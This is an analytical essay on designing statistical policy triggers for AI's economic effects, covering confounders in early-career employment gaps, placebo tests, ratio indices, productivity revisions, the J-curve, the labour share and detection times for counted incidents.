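| Layoff notices | Each employer, by leaving the box blank | An inquiry into particular layoffs |
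| Online profiles | The data firm, or people who stop updating profiles | A closer look at one industry |

California's claims are the strongest candidate for an automatic trigger. A public agency holds them, they arrive within weeks, and helping claimants is useful whatever caused their job loss. The law would have to fix the list of exposed occupations, the seasonal adjustment and the date after which revisions no longer count. It would also have to allow for changes in the benefit. If the state raised the $450 limit, more laid-off workers would probably apply, and claims could cross a threshold without any additional layoffs. The exposure score based on Claude use depends on what usage data Anthropic decides to publish, so the other exposure score would be safer.

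A government could reduce the risk of losing access to payroll data by buying it under a long contract or requiring large payroll companies to report it. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Workforce Research Hub at the Department of Labor, which would work with BLS and the Census Bureau to regularly analyse AI's effects on jobs. Such a hub could hold the contracts, keep the method fixed between versions and compare payroll records with official ones. It would need a legal right to the data to do this reliably, because a voluntary agreement could end as the Federal Reserve's did.

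## Separating AI's effect from other causes

Payroll records show that young workers are faring worse in jobs exposed to AI, but they don't establish that AI is the cause. The pandemic, higher interest rates and remote work also affected exposed jobs differently from other jobs. Statisticians call a factor that affects the outcome and differs between the groups a confounder, and collecting more data does not remove its effect.

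Suppose AI has had no effect on jobs, but higher interest rates have cut employment in exposed occupations by 4 percent relative to others. A survey with a standard error of 4 points would typically find a gap of −4, with a 95 percent interval from −11.8 to +3.8. That includes the correct answer, zero. A payroll database with 100 times as much independent data would have a standard error of 0.4 and an interval from −4.8 to −3.2, which excludes it. The typical total error is

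typical error = √(bias² + standard error²)

so a hundredfold increase in data reduces it only from 5.7 points to 4.0. If a trigger fired whenever the gap was statistically significant, it would fire by mistake about 17 percent of the time with the survey and almost always with the database.

### What controls do to the early-career gap

Researchers try to control for a confounder by comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones that are similar in that respect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did this for the 18-point gap between young workers in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The table's last column is 2.8 times the standard error.

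| Control added | Gap, ages 22 to 25 | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points | 3.6 | 10 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 | 11 |
| Remote work in job advertisements | −15.2 points | 4.6 | 13 |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points | 5.3 | 15 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 | 16 |

With all three controls, the 95 percent interval runs from about −19 to +3 points. The estimate is less precise because exposed occupations tend to employ graduates and allow remote work, which leaves few similar occupations to compare them with. The study would need about four times as much independent data to detect an 8-point gap reliably, but there are only about 600 occupations to compare. Adding controls to reduce bias therefore lengthens the detection lag, because the gap has to grow larger before the study can detect it.

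### Interest rates

The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), both economists at Google, argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that the rate increases explain the gap better than AI does. They find that job advertisements in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. About 38 percent of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, which they consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs. The share is less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

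A general hiring freeze can also look like a loss of junior jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. If employers hire and dismiss nobody for a year, the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Employment at ages 22 to 25 falls by 25 percent, while every older group stays the same size because younger colleagues age into it. In the job advertisements they studied, junior and senior vacancies fell roughly in parallel.

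In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reply that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little AI exposure. This is why the interest-rate control barely changes the gap in the table. But the sensitivity measure comes from interest-rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects effects on goods-producing industries. If the 2022 increases affected software and finance in a new way, the control would not capture it. Still, the gap has kept widening since rates peaked, which is hard to explain by interest rates alone.

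In the Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) uses government records that link workers to employers and finds that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. Interest rates could have contributed. Tucker estimates that unexpected changes in monetary policy may account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 points, though they do not seem to explain why hiring fell so quickly. The remaining 9 points could still have causes other than AI.

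### Over-hiring, education and remote work

Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. A 2022 US tax change also made software development more expensive by requiring companies to deduct its cost over five years. If these were the main causes, the gap should shrink when technology companies are left out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that it shrinks only slightly, and that leaving out computer occupations makes almost no difference.

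Over-hiring elsewhere could still explain part of the decline. In the payroll records, young workers' employment in exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then fell by about 30. By November 2022, the fall had roughly reversed the pandemic gain. The remaining 17 points took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

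Education is harder to rule out. Young graduates may have learned less during the pandemic, which would hurt exposed occupations because they employ more graduates. In that case the smaller estimate of 9 points is the better one. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that universities teach, controlling for education would remove part of AI's own effect. The data do not show which is right, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, which leaves little to compare the most graduate-heavy jobs with. However, exposed jobs that employ few graduates have also declined, so poorer schooling is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

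Remote work could reduce junior hiring because managers find it harder to train people they rarely meet. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, according to a CBS News report on why graduates are having trouble finding jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that unemployment among graduates under 29 rose by a fifth, to an average of 3.7 percent in 2022 to 2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 percentage points. The New York Fed's study also found that AI exposure had little effect.

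Timing can also help separate the effects of AI and remote work, since remote work spread almost three years before ChatGPT. Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026) describes a working paper in which Mask, an economist there, finds that people entering remote-friendly occupations at any time after 2020 earn about 2 percent less. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a gap even in occupations that people cannot do from home, such as bank tellers and receptionists. These findings are compatible because a fall in starting pay or a rise in graduate unemployment is a different outcome from a shift in employment between occupations.

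### The decline that began before ChatGPT

Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, argue that unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations began to rise too early for AI to be the root cause. They used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each occupation and state was claiming benefits. This risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in highly exposed occupations than in those with little exposure. The difference began to shrink in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025. Risk in the most exposed occupations rose before ChatGPT's release and then levelled off, whereas a growing effect of AI should have pushed it higher.

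The study also shows how a confounder can change a conclusion. When Frank and colleagues dated AI's arrival to November 2022, they found a large and highly significant increase in risk for exposed occupations. They then allowed for the possibility that exposed occupations respond differently to the federal funds rate, the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. With this adjustment, the apparent effect of AI was no longer significant and added less than 0.1 percentage points to the share of variation the model explained.

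This does not show that interest rates caused the whole increase. Rates were high for most of the period after ChatGPT's release, so their estimated effect could include the effects of anything else that affected exposed jobs in those years, including AI. The records also group workers into only 22 broad occupations and leave out most new graduates, who cannot claim.

To include graduates, Frank and colleagues examined 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than those of 2013 to 2020 to start in the tenth of jobs most exposed to AI, but this decline began before ChatGPT's release. They were also less likely to start in well-paid jobs, which suggests that the job market for graduates was weak overall. Frank and colleagues also matched profiles to 3 million course syllabi. Among people who started work after ChatGPT's release, those whose courses covered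 more AI-exposed tasks found jobs slightly faster. This is evidence against the idea that AI had made their education worthless, although the effect is small and students choose their own courses.

Other evidence conflicts on when the decline began. Tucker finds that hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release, but also that some trends had changed earlier, around the start of the pandemic. The economist David Deming dates the fall in junior hiring to about six months before the release, according to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024 once they control for everything affecting a whole firm, and they accept that other factors explain at least part of the earlier fall.

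A decline that started in 2024 would fit AI better than one that started in 2022. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that companies could not connect ChatGPT's model to their own systems until March 2023, and that in late 2023 fewer than 10 percent of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. In *What is really happening to jobs*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research similarly argues that other causes are plausible for the decline around 2022 and that AI becomes a more plausible cause by 2024. An early start therefore shows that something else contributed, but it does not rule out a later effect of AI.

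### Placebo tests and earlier recessions

A placebo test can show how often a gap this large appears without generative AI. Meng and Chen applied the same comparison to earlier periods in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), using government records from 21 states. For people aged 22 to 24, they measured how employment changed in the most exposed fifth of industries relative to other industries, then subtracted the same difference for people aged 35 to 44. The table gives the results in log points, which are close to percentages when small.

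| Group | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, exposed industries | −10.8 | −25.9 | −14.3 |
| Young, other industries | +6.2 | −9.0 | +8.2 |
| Older, exposed industries | −6.8 | −7.7 | +2.3 |
| Older, other industries | −6.5 | −10.1 | +6.9 |
| Young gap minus older gap | −16.8 | −19.3 | −17.8 |

The bottom row is almost the same in all three periods, although generative AI did not exist in the first two. Young workers in exposed industries seem to suffer disproportionately whenever hiring weakens. Older workers in these industries lost jobs in both recessions but not in the recent period, when their gain was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

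In 30 three-year periods between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2008–09 recession, the central 95 percent of results ran from −8.4 to +8.3, so the recent −17.8 is unusual for normal times. A trigger set at −8.4 would have fired in both recessions, so its estimated false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent applies only to normal times. Even that estimate is uncertain, because the periods overlap and only about five could fit into those years without sharing data.

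Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure scores among industries 999 times to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the recent one. When any industry could receive any score, a gap that large appeared in about 0.2 percent of shuffles. When scores were shuffled only within broad sectors, such as finance, it appeared in about 12 percent. Something that affected whole sectors could therefore have produced much of the pattern. A trigger's false-alarm rate depends on which industries are treated as comparable, as well as on the amount of data.

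### When AI also affects the comparison group

The comparison is also biased if AI affects the less exposed group, for instance because displaced workers move into it. *Graduating Into Disruption*, a September 2026 working paper from the U.S. Census Bureau, finds that first earnings fell by 13 percent for graduates of the most exposed tenth of college majors after ChatGPT's release. About half of the drop came from a shift towards lower-paying sectors such as restaurants and retail. If AI caused that shift, it added workers to the less exposed group.

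Suppose exposed and less exposed occupations each have 100 jobs. AI eliminates 4 exposed jobs, and 3 of the people who lose them find new jobs created in less exposed occupations. Employment falls by 4 percent in exposed occupations and rises by 3 percent in less exposed ones, so the measured gap is 7 points, although total employment has fallen by only one job. Now suppose instead that AI makes all employers cautious, and exposed occupations lose 4 jobs while less exposed ones lose 3. The gap is 1 point, but 7 jobs have gone. A trigger set between 1 and 7 points would fire in the first case but not in the second, where more jobs were lost.

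Both problems could affect the early-career gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no meaningful change in how often workers switched between more and less exposed occupations. But a graduate who goes straight from university to a restaurant job has never held an exposed job, so she does not count as switching. Young workers' employment in less exposed jobs grew by about 10 percent, and if some of that growth came from such graduates, the gap exaggerates the loss of exposed jobs. Meng and Chen's comparison also subtracts older workers' results, so their estimate would be zero if AI cut young and older workers' jobs by the same percentage in exposed industries.

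National totals avoid both distortions because they count every job, so a government needs to watch them as well as the gap.

### Why a published ratio cannot show displacement

Some indicators have a confounder built into their calculation. OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy observatory, uses LinkedIn data to publish an index of how fast hiring of people with AI skills is growing compared with all hiring. A 10-point rise in the index could mean that AI-skilled hiring grew by 10 percent while total hiring stayed flat, or that AI-skilled hiring stayed flat while total hiring fell by 10 percent. OECD.AI does not publish the two counts, so outsiders cannot tell which happened.

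*Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, by Riccardo Bertamini and colleagues, proves that an analyst who has only this index and employment figures cannot work out how many jobs AI displaced. Leaving out scaling factors, the association that a regression finds is

association = (γ − 1) × link between total hiring and employment + displacement effect + effect of shared shocks

γ is the percentage change in AI-skilled hiring that goes with a 1 percent change in total hiring. If γ is 0.5, a recession that cuts total hiring by 20 percent cuts AI-skilled hiring by only 10 percent. The index then rises by 10 points as employment falls, so AI seems to be destroying jobs even if it has displaced nobody. Shared shocks, such as a collapse in technology investment, can also move AI hiring and employment together without either causing the other.

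The regression gives one number, but the displacement effect, the shared shocks and γ are all unknown, so any result is compatible with any amount of displacement, including none. More years of data do not solve this problem. Controlling for differences between countries and years does not solve it either, because each adjustment adds an unknown as well as an equation.

Even without the ratio problem, the comparison of 24 European countries by Bertamini and colleagues could not reliably detect an effect as small as its estimate, which was 0.47 points less annual employment growth for each standard deviation of the index. Estonia alone accounts for 61 percent of the influence on the estimate's uncertainty, because its hiring index was extremely high in 2019. Latvia's was almost as high. The 24 countries are only about as informative as 2.3 equally influential ones, which changes the minimum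 detectable effect:

minimum detectable effect = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈₀) × standard error ≈ 8.9 × 0.24 = 2.13 points

The t values replace the usual 1.96 and 0.84. They grow without limit as the effective number of countries approaches one, and extra years from the same few countries would not lower them. The effective number of 2.3 is uncertain. Another way of weighting the countries gives 5.5 and a floor of 0.86, still nearly twice the estimate.

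The association is also fragile. Leaving out Türkiye reduces it to 0.35, while leaving out Estonia raises it to 0.73. In a second dataset that runs to 2025, the association disappears without 2021, the year Europe's labour force survey changed. Two versions of the hiring index for the same countries and years also had opposite signs in at least 81 of 208 cases.

Publishing the counts would let researchers measure γ and remove the first term of the equation. Shared shocks would remain, so the estimate could become less accurate. Suppose AI displaces nobody, the hiring cycle adds 0.5 to the association and shared shocks subtract 0.3. The ratio gives +0.2, but removing the hiring cycle leaves −0.3, which is further from the true effect of zero. Publication also wouldn't spread the evidence across more countries.

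Publishing the counts behind a ratio would help show why it changed. Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare pairs of AI models, publishes its records. Bertamini and colleagues used them to study a fall in the Claude models' share of comparisons from 34.6 to 16.4 percent in mid-2024. The models' win rate against the same opponents had not changed. Their share fell because the site added 14 new models, which took 57 percent of the later comparisons. If a law bases a trigger on a hiring ratio, it should require the publisher to release both counts and keep old versions of them. Otherwise, an ordinary recession could set off the trigger and no one could tell that the recession was the cause.

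### Requiring proof of cause or responding to the harm

Legislators can write a trigger that fires only when evidence shows that AI caused the harm, or one that fires on the harm whatever its cause. Requiring proof of cause could delay the response for years. By July 2025, the shortfall in young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI had reached 15 percent. In August 2026, 45 months after ChatGPT's release, Brynjolfsson and colleagues still described their findings as facts to investigate rather than estimates of AI's effect. A trigger set at a 10 percent shortfall would therefore have fired by July 2025, but if it also required proof of cause, it would not have fired by August 2026.

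Frank and colleagues argue that settling the question requires data that link workers to their employers' actual use of AI. Exposure scores are a weak substitute. In another Census Bureau paper, firms with exposure one standard deviation higher were only 1 to 8 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms in the same sector. Linked data would help but might not be enough, because companies that adopt AI may already be growing faster than others, and companies that have not adopted it may stop hiring in anticipation of doing so.

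A law could instead ask employers for the cause, but their answers may depend on the consequences of giving them. Brookings notes that an executive would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit hiring too many people. On New York's official form, by contrast, no company had cited AI or automation in the first year or so. If extra benefits for workers depended on the answer, employers might blame AI more readily.

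Identifying the cause matters most when a policy would help with one cause but not another. If interest rates were causing the problem, a tax on AI would do little to help. Retraining people away from fields exposed to AI could hurt them if the problem were temporary, especially since Frank and colleagues find that graduates with more exposed coursework did slightly better. Income support helps whatever the cause, so its trigger doesn't need to identify one, but triggers for taxes and limits on AI need some evidence that AI is the cause.

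A law could use both. When the harm crossed a threshold, benefits would begin, and so would an official inquiry with a deadline and access to employers' records. Any measures aimed at AI would depend on the inquiry's findings. Legislators would have to specify in advance which rival explanations the inquiry must test and how strong the evidence must be. They would also have to decide what happens if the inquiry is inconclusive, which is the most likely result on the evidence so far.

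## Detecting AI in productivity and output figures

An insurer can use AI to process the same number of claims with fewer clerks, or more claims with the same number of clerks. Output per hour rises in both cases, but employment falls only in the first, so productivity figures could show an effect of AI that does not appear in employment figures. However, productivity figures are noisier and are revised for years.

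### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked, so its growth is roughly output growth minus growth in hours. The main US figure covers about three quarters of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces. It leaves out government and most non-profits because statisticians estimate these organisations' output mainly from their spending. If AI let a state benefits office handle twice as many applications, the figure would not change.

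Total factor productivity also allows for capital, such as machines, buildings and software:

total factor productivity growth = output growth − labour share × growth in hours − capital share × growth in capital

Suppose output grows by 3 percent, hours by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, and workers receive 60 percent of income. Labour productivity grows by 2 percent, but total factor productivity grows by only 3 − 0.6 − 1.6 = 0.8 percent. The other 1.2 points of labour productivity growth come from giving each worker more equipment. Because total factor productivity is whatever remains after the subtraction, it absorbs the errors in every other term. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) reports that total factor productivity figures have often come out several years late.

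Labour productivity figures come out sooner, within 40 days of the end of a quarter, but BLS reports growth at an annual rate, which magnifies errors. If statisticians overestimate one quarter's output by 0.5 percent, growth looks 2 points too high in that quarter and 2 points too low in the next. Jacobs and van Norden (2016), in *Why are initial estimates of productivity growth so unreliable?*, add that revisions to output and hours are not closely correlated, so they do not cancel out.

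*How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024), a study by BLS economists covering 2000 to 2015, found that the first estimate of a quarter's growth differed from the estimate five years later by an average of 1.64 percentage points. The first estimates explained less than half of the variation in the later ones. Most of the revisions came from changes to output, as tax records and fuller surveys replaced projections. Some came from new definitions, such as the decision in 2013 to count research and development as investment, which barely changed average productivity growth but moved individual quarters by up to 2.7 percentage points.

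### How many quarters a rise takes to detect

Suppose AI permanently raises productivity growth, and the average before the rise is known exactly. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of σ and the quarters are independent, the average of n quarters has a standard error of σ/√n. Setting the minimum detectable effect, 2.8 × σ/√n, equal to the rise gives

quarters needed = (2.8 × σ / rise)²

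With a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting a 1-point rise takes about 70 quarters and a 3-point rise about 8. The official data have a similar standard deviation, which Glaser and colleagues report as 2.90 points for estimates made after five years and 2.42 for the first estimates. The first estimates probably vary less because they rely partly on projections, so the lower figure does not mean that a government could detect a change sooner.

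Detection depends most on the size of the rise, and forecasts of it vary widely. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that Anthropic's researchers estimated in November 2025 that AI could add 1.8 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, and later lowered the estimate to 1.0–1.2 points. Most private-sector economists expect 0.1–0.3 points.

| Rise in annual growth | Quarters needed (σ = 2.90) | Years |
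|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points (middle of the private-sector range) | 1,650 | 410 |
| 1.0 points (low end of Anthropic's later range) | 66 | 16 |
| 1.8 points (Anthropic's earlier estimate) | 21 | 5 |
| 3.0 points | 8 | 2 |

Serial correlation, the tendency of one quarter's growth to resemble or offset the last, changes these detection times. If the correlation between neighbouring quarters is ρ and fades steadily with distance, it multiplies the number of quarters needed by about (1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.2 would lengthen the wait for a 1-point rise from 66 quarters to 99, and a correlation of −0.2 would shorten it to 44. Business cycles raise the correlation because weak quarters tend to come together, while errors in the level of output lower it because they raise measured growth in one quarter and reduce it in the next.

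The formula is also optimistic in treating the earlier average as known. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) compares growth of 2.3 percent a year since late 2019 with 1.5 percent between late 2007 and late 2019. Those periods contain 27 and 48 quarters, so with a standard deviation of 2.90 the difference of 0.8 points has a standard error of

2.90 × √(1/27 + 1/48) ≈ 0.70 points

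The 95 percent confidence interval for the speed-up runs from −0.6 to +2.2 points, so the speed-up is not statistically significant, whatever its cause. Waiting longer would lower the minimum detectable effect, but with a baseline of 48 quarters it can never fall below about 1.2 points.

### How long economists took to notice past changes

US productivity growth slowed from about 3 percent a year to about 1.5 percent in the early 1970s, then returned to nearly 3 percent in the mid-1990s. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) collects the estimates that official forecasters published at the time. In 1970 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers put long-run growth at 2.8 percent. It lowered its estimate to 2.4 percent in 1974 and 2.1 percent in 1977, but did not reach 1.5 percent until 1979, about six years after the slowdown began.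 The council's estimate was still 1.3 percent in early 1999 and rose to 2.0 percent a year later.

A simple rule reproduces most of this behaviour. Each year, forecasters move their estimate of the trend by 11.5 percent of the gap between the latest growth figure and their previous estimate. If the trend rises by 1.5 points, they recognise half of the rise after nearly six years. Moving by 22 percent of the gap would cut that to under three years, but one year of growth that was 3 points too high by chance would raise the estimated trend by almost 0.7 points.

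Adding other data can speed up detection. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich combined productivity with hourly pay and consumer spending, which should follow the same trend in the long run. Their model assumes that trend growth is either high (2.9 percent) or low (1.3 percent) and estimates the probability of each. Using only the data available at the time, it would have detected the 1990s acceleration within two years, whereas the formula above gives more than six years for a change of that size. Kahn and Rich (2003) had found earlier that productivity data alone were not enough.

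The model did worse when growth slowed again. In mid-2005 it began to signal a return to low growth because pay was rising slowly. Statisticians then revised pay upwards, and with this better data the model's estimated probability of low growth fell below 5 percent by November 2006. Kahn and Rich called the warning a "false alarm", but it was probably right. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (2017) reports that business productivity growth averaged 3.22 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and only 1.33 percent from 2004 to 2015.

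Some uncertainty about productivity growth remains for years. Goto and colleagues estimate that after 12 more years of data, the error in an estimate of trend labour productivity growth is still about half its original size, and about 60 percent for total factor productivity. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares the forecasts behind the federal budget, first put underlying total factor productivity growth for 2010 at 1.2 percent, then revised it to 3.0 percent in 2021.

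### The productivity J-curve

Even a precise estimate could mislead, because AI may lower measured productivity before raising it. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Companies that adopt a major new technology have to retrain staff, reorganise work and build new processes. Statisticians count the hours spent on this as input but mostly do not count the results as output.

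Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It assigns 5 of them to redesign its work around AI, so output falls to 95 units and measured productivity drops by 5 percent. If the redesign is worth the 5 units forgone, the company has produced as much as before, but the output figures omit the redesign. Once the redesign is finished, the 5 workers return to production and all 100 together make 110 units a year. Measured productivity is now 16 percent higher than the year before and 10 percent higher than at the start. These figures overstate AI's contribution because part of the gain is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment.

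A trigger based on faster productivity growth could therefore stay off while adoption is fastest. The theory also makes weak figures hard to interpret, because either heavy investment in AI or AI that does not work well could produce them. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, acknowledges both possibilities in Ma's *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (2026).

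Spending on data centres raises GDP even if nobody ever uses the AI. Statisticians subtract imported chips, but they count construction and equipment made in the US. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026 on the first estimate, and that investment in computers and related equipment grew by 37.4 percent. A trigger based on output growth could therefore fire because companies were building AI rather than because AI was changing anyone's work.

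### Whether AI explains the recent figures

Labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to revised BLS figures published on 8 December. The first estimate was 3.6 percent. If later revisions resemble those of 2000 to 2015, the final figure could plausibly be from about 1 to 8 percent. Growth over four quarters, which is less noisy, was 2.4 percent. In May, Fortune (2026) had reported that productivity growth had "barely budged" in recent years by many measures and had slowed in the first quarter.

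Economists disagreed even about how fast productivity grew in 2025. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the past decade, and argued that the US was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". Ma reports that he relied on a large downward revision to job growth and a forecast that GDP had grown by 3.7 percent in the fourth quarter. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that the official estimate of GDP growth that quarter was only 1.4 percent, partly because of the government shutdown, and puts productivity growth for the year at about 1.9 percent. BLS later estimated productivity growth at 2.2 percent for the year as a whole, or 2.8 percent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4*. The second BLS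 figure would have set off a trigger of "2.5 percent growth in 2025", but the first would not.

Brynjolfsson said confirming the trend would take several more periods of strong growth. According to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*, he also co-founded an AI consulting firm. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics agrees that AI is making a large contribution. He points out that output in information and communication technology rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment there fell.

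Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, offers a different explanation in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. He argues that companies kept more workers than they needed during the pandemic and have since let their workforces shrink. Output has grown at its usual pace while hours worked have grown more slowly. In the 1990s boom, by contrast, output accelerated. One measure of total factor productivity, which removes the effect of using staff and equipment more intensively, grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026.

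If AI were replacing workers, output would also grow normally while hours fell, so the national figures alone cannot show whether AI is the cause. Luck's comparison of industries is better evidence. Industries that had held on to the most workers through 2021 later had the sharpest slowdown in hours, while none of six measures of AI exposure predicted which industries cut back or became more productive. But the industry productivity data end in 2024, and Luck accepts that they cannot rule out effects inside individual firms.

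Federal Reserve economists similarly judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) that AI's effect on productivity is small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter, when output grew by 4.9 percent and hours did not change. That quarter fits Luck's account less well, but one quarter should not change the economists' conclusion much.

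### The labour share of income

If AI replaces workers, more income may go to the owners of companies and less to employees. The labour share, the percentage of output paid to workers as compensation, was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS, the lowest in a series that began in 1947. The share falls when productivity grows faster than hourly pay adjusted for the prices of what businesses sell.

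The labour share is subject to revisions in both output and pay. BLS raised output growth for the third quarter by 1.2 points at an annual rate, or about 0.3 percent of that quarter's output. With pay and prices unchanged, this would lower the labour share by about 0.16 points. In the same release, BLS cut growth in hourly pay for the second quarter by 1.0 point, enough to lower the share by another 0.13 points. Revisions this large could easily switch a trigger set at 53 percent on or off.

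The J-curve also distorts the labour share. While companies are reorganising around AI, their workers' pay counts as compensation but much of what the workers produce does not count as output, so the measured share is too high. It falls later, when the investment pays off as profit. A fall is also hard to attribute to AI, because the share was already declining in the 2000s, long before generative AI, and it falls when prices rise faster than pay or when a few very profitable companies grow.

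### Policies that could depend on these figures

The Federal Reserve and the CBO have to estimate productivity growth whatever its cause, and both can change course as new data arrive, but their mistakes still do economic harm. Kahn and Rich describe a widely held view that policymakers missed the 1970s productivity slowdown and set interest rates too low, contributing to double-digit inflation. In February 2026 the CBO added an AI productivity gain to its forecast for the first time. Luck calculates that if the recent acceleration in productivity proves temporary, federal borrowing could be about $2.2 trillion higher over ten years than expected.

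A policy that shares the gains from growth could also use these figures. A government might pay a public dividend that rises gradually with a five-year average of productivity growth, or as the labour share falls, without having to show that AI caused either change. Revisions to the figures would then change the payment slightly instead of switching it on or off, and the government could correct an error the following year.

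Emergency help for displaced workers and limits on deploying AI should not depend on productivity and output figures. Suppose a law took effect whenever the first estimate of quarterly productivity growth exceeded 4 percent. From 2000 to 2015, first estimates averaged 2.2 percent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. If they followed a bell curve, about 23 percent of quarters would cross the threshold, or nearly one a year, with no change in the trend. Averaging over eight quarters would prevent most of these false alarms, but could reliably detect only rises of about 3 points or more. Such an average might help confirm that AI had transformed the economy, but two years is too long for displaced workers to wait for help.

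## Counting incidents and social harms

Many harms people fear from AI are separate events that agencies can count, such as a hacked company or a death after long conversations with a chatbot. A complete count has no sampling error, but the number of events still varies by chance from month to month, even when the risk stays the same.

### What an empty record rules out

Suppose a regulator has watched for a certain kind of AI accident for n months and seen none. If the chance of an accident in any month is p, the chance of n quiet months in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so the 95 percent upper limit on the rate is

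upper limit = 3/n per period

After 48 months without an accident, the upper limit on the rate is 0.0625 accidents a month, or one every 16 months. Ruling out a rate above one a decade would take 30 years without an accident. The same rule gives the 2 percent limit for New York's layoff notices, where n is about 160.

The rule assumes that the risk is constant, so four years without an incident are weak evidence about the fifth if the AI systems in use have become much more capable.

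### How long a doubling takes to detect

If events happen independently, a count that averages μ has a standard deviation of √μ. Suppose the normal rate is known and a regulator tests only for increases, with a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power. To detect a rise to r times the normal rate, the regulator has to watch for long enough that this many events would normally occur:

normal events needed = [(1.645 + 0.84 × √r)/(r − 1)]²

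An 80% chance of detecting a doubled event rate with a one-sided 5% test requires a monitoring period in which about eight events, (1.645 + 1.19)², would be expected at the normal rate. For an event that normally happens once a year, that is about eight years, and by then there will have been about eight extra events.

| Normal frequency | 10 percent rise | 50 percent rise | Doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
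| Normal events needed | 640 | 29 | 8 |
| Once a year | 640 years | 29 years | 8 years |
| Once a month | 53 years | 2.4 years | 8 months |
| 170 a month | 3.8 months | 5 days | 1.4 days |

The formula approximates counts with a bell curve, which slightly overstates power when counts are small. If the usual count is eight events, the threshold has to be 14 to keep false alarms below 5 percent, which gives 73 percent power. Reaching 80 percent power takes a usual count of about nine.

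A bigger problem for new kinds of harm is that nobody knows the normal rate. If the regulator has to estimate it from an earlier period of the same length, each period must be long enough to expect about 18 events at the normal rate. For an event that normally happens once a year, that means about 18 years of records before the change and 18 after it.

### When one event outweighs the rest

Incident counts give every event the same weight, although events can differ greatly in size. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built from media reports, has one entry for a resident of Indore, India, who lost about $2,000 to a voice-cloning scam. It also has one entry for a software platform used by scam networks with $75 million in proceeds. Both appear in Atherton's (2026) *AI Incident Roundup* for May to July.

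Averaging the losses does not solve this. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 AI-enabled frauds cost $1 million each and the other costs $10 billion, so the true average is about $11 million. In a year with 200 frauds, there is an 82 percent chance that none is the huge one, and the average comes out at $1 million. If one is, the average is $51 million. A trigger set at $20 million would stay off in most years and then fire because of a single fraud, although the underlying risk never changed. At 200 frauds a year, it would take about 15 years, or 3,000 frauds, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one huge fraud.

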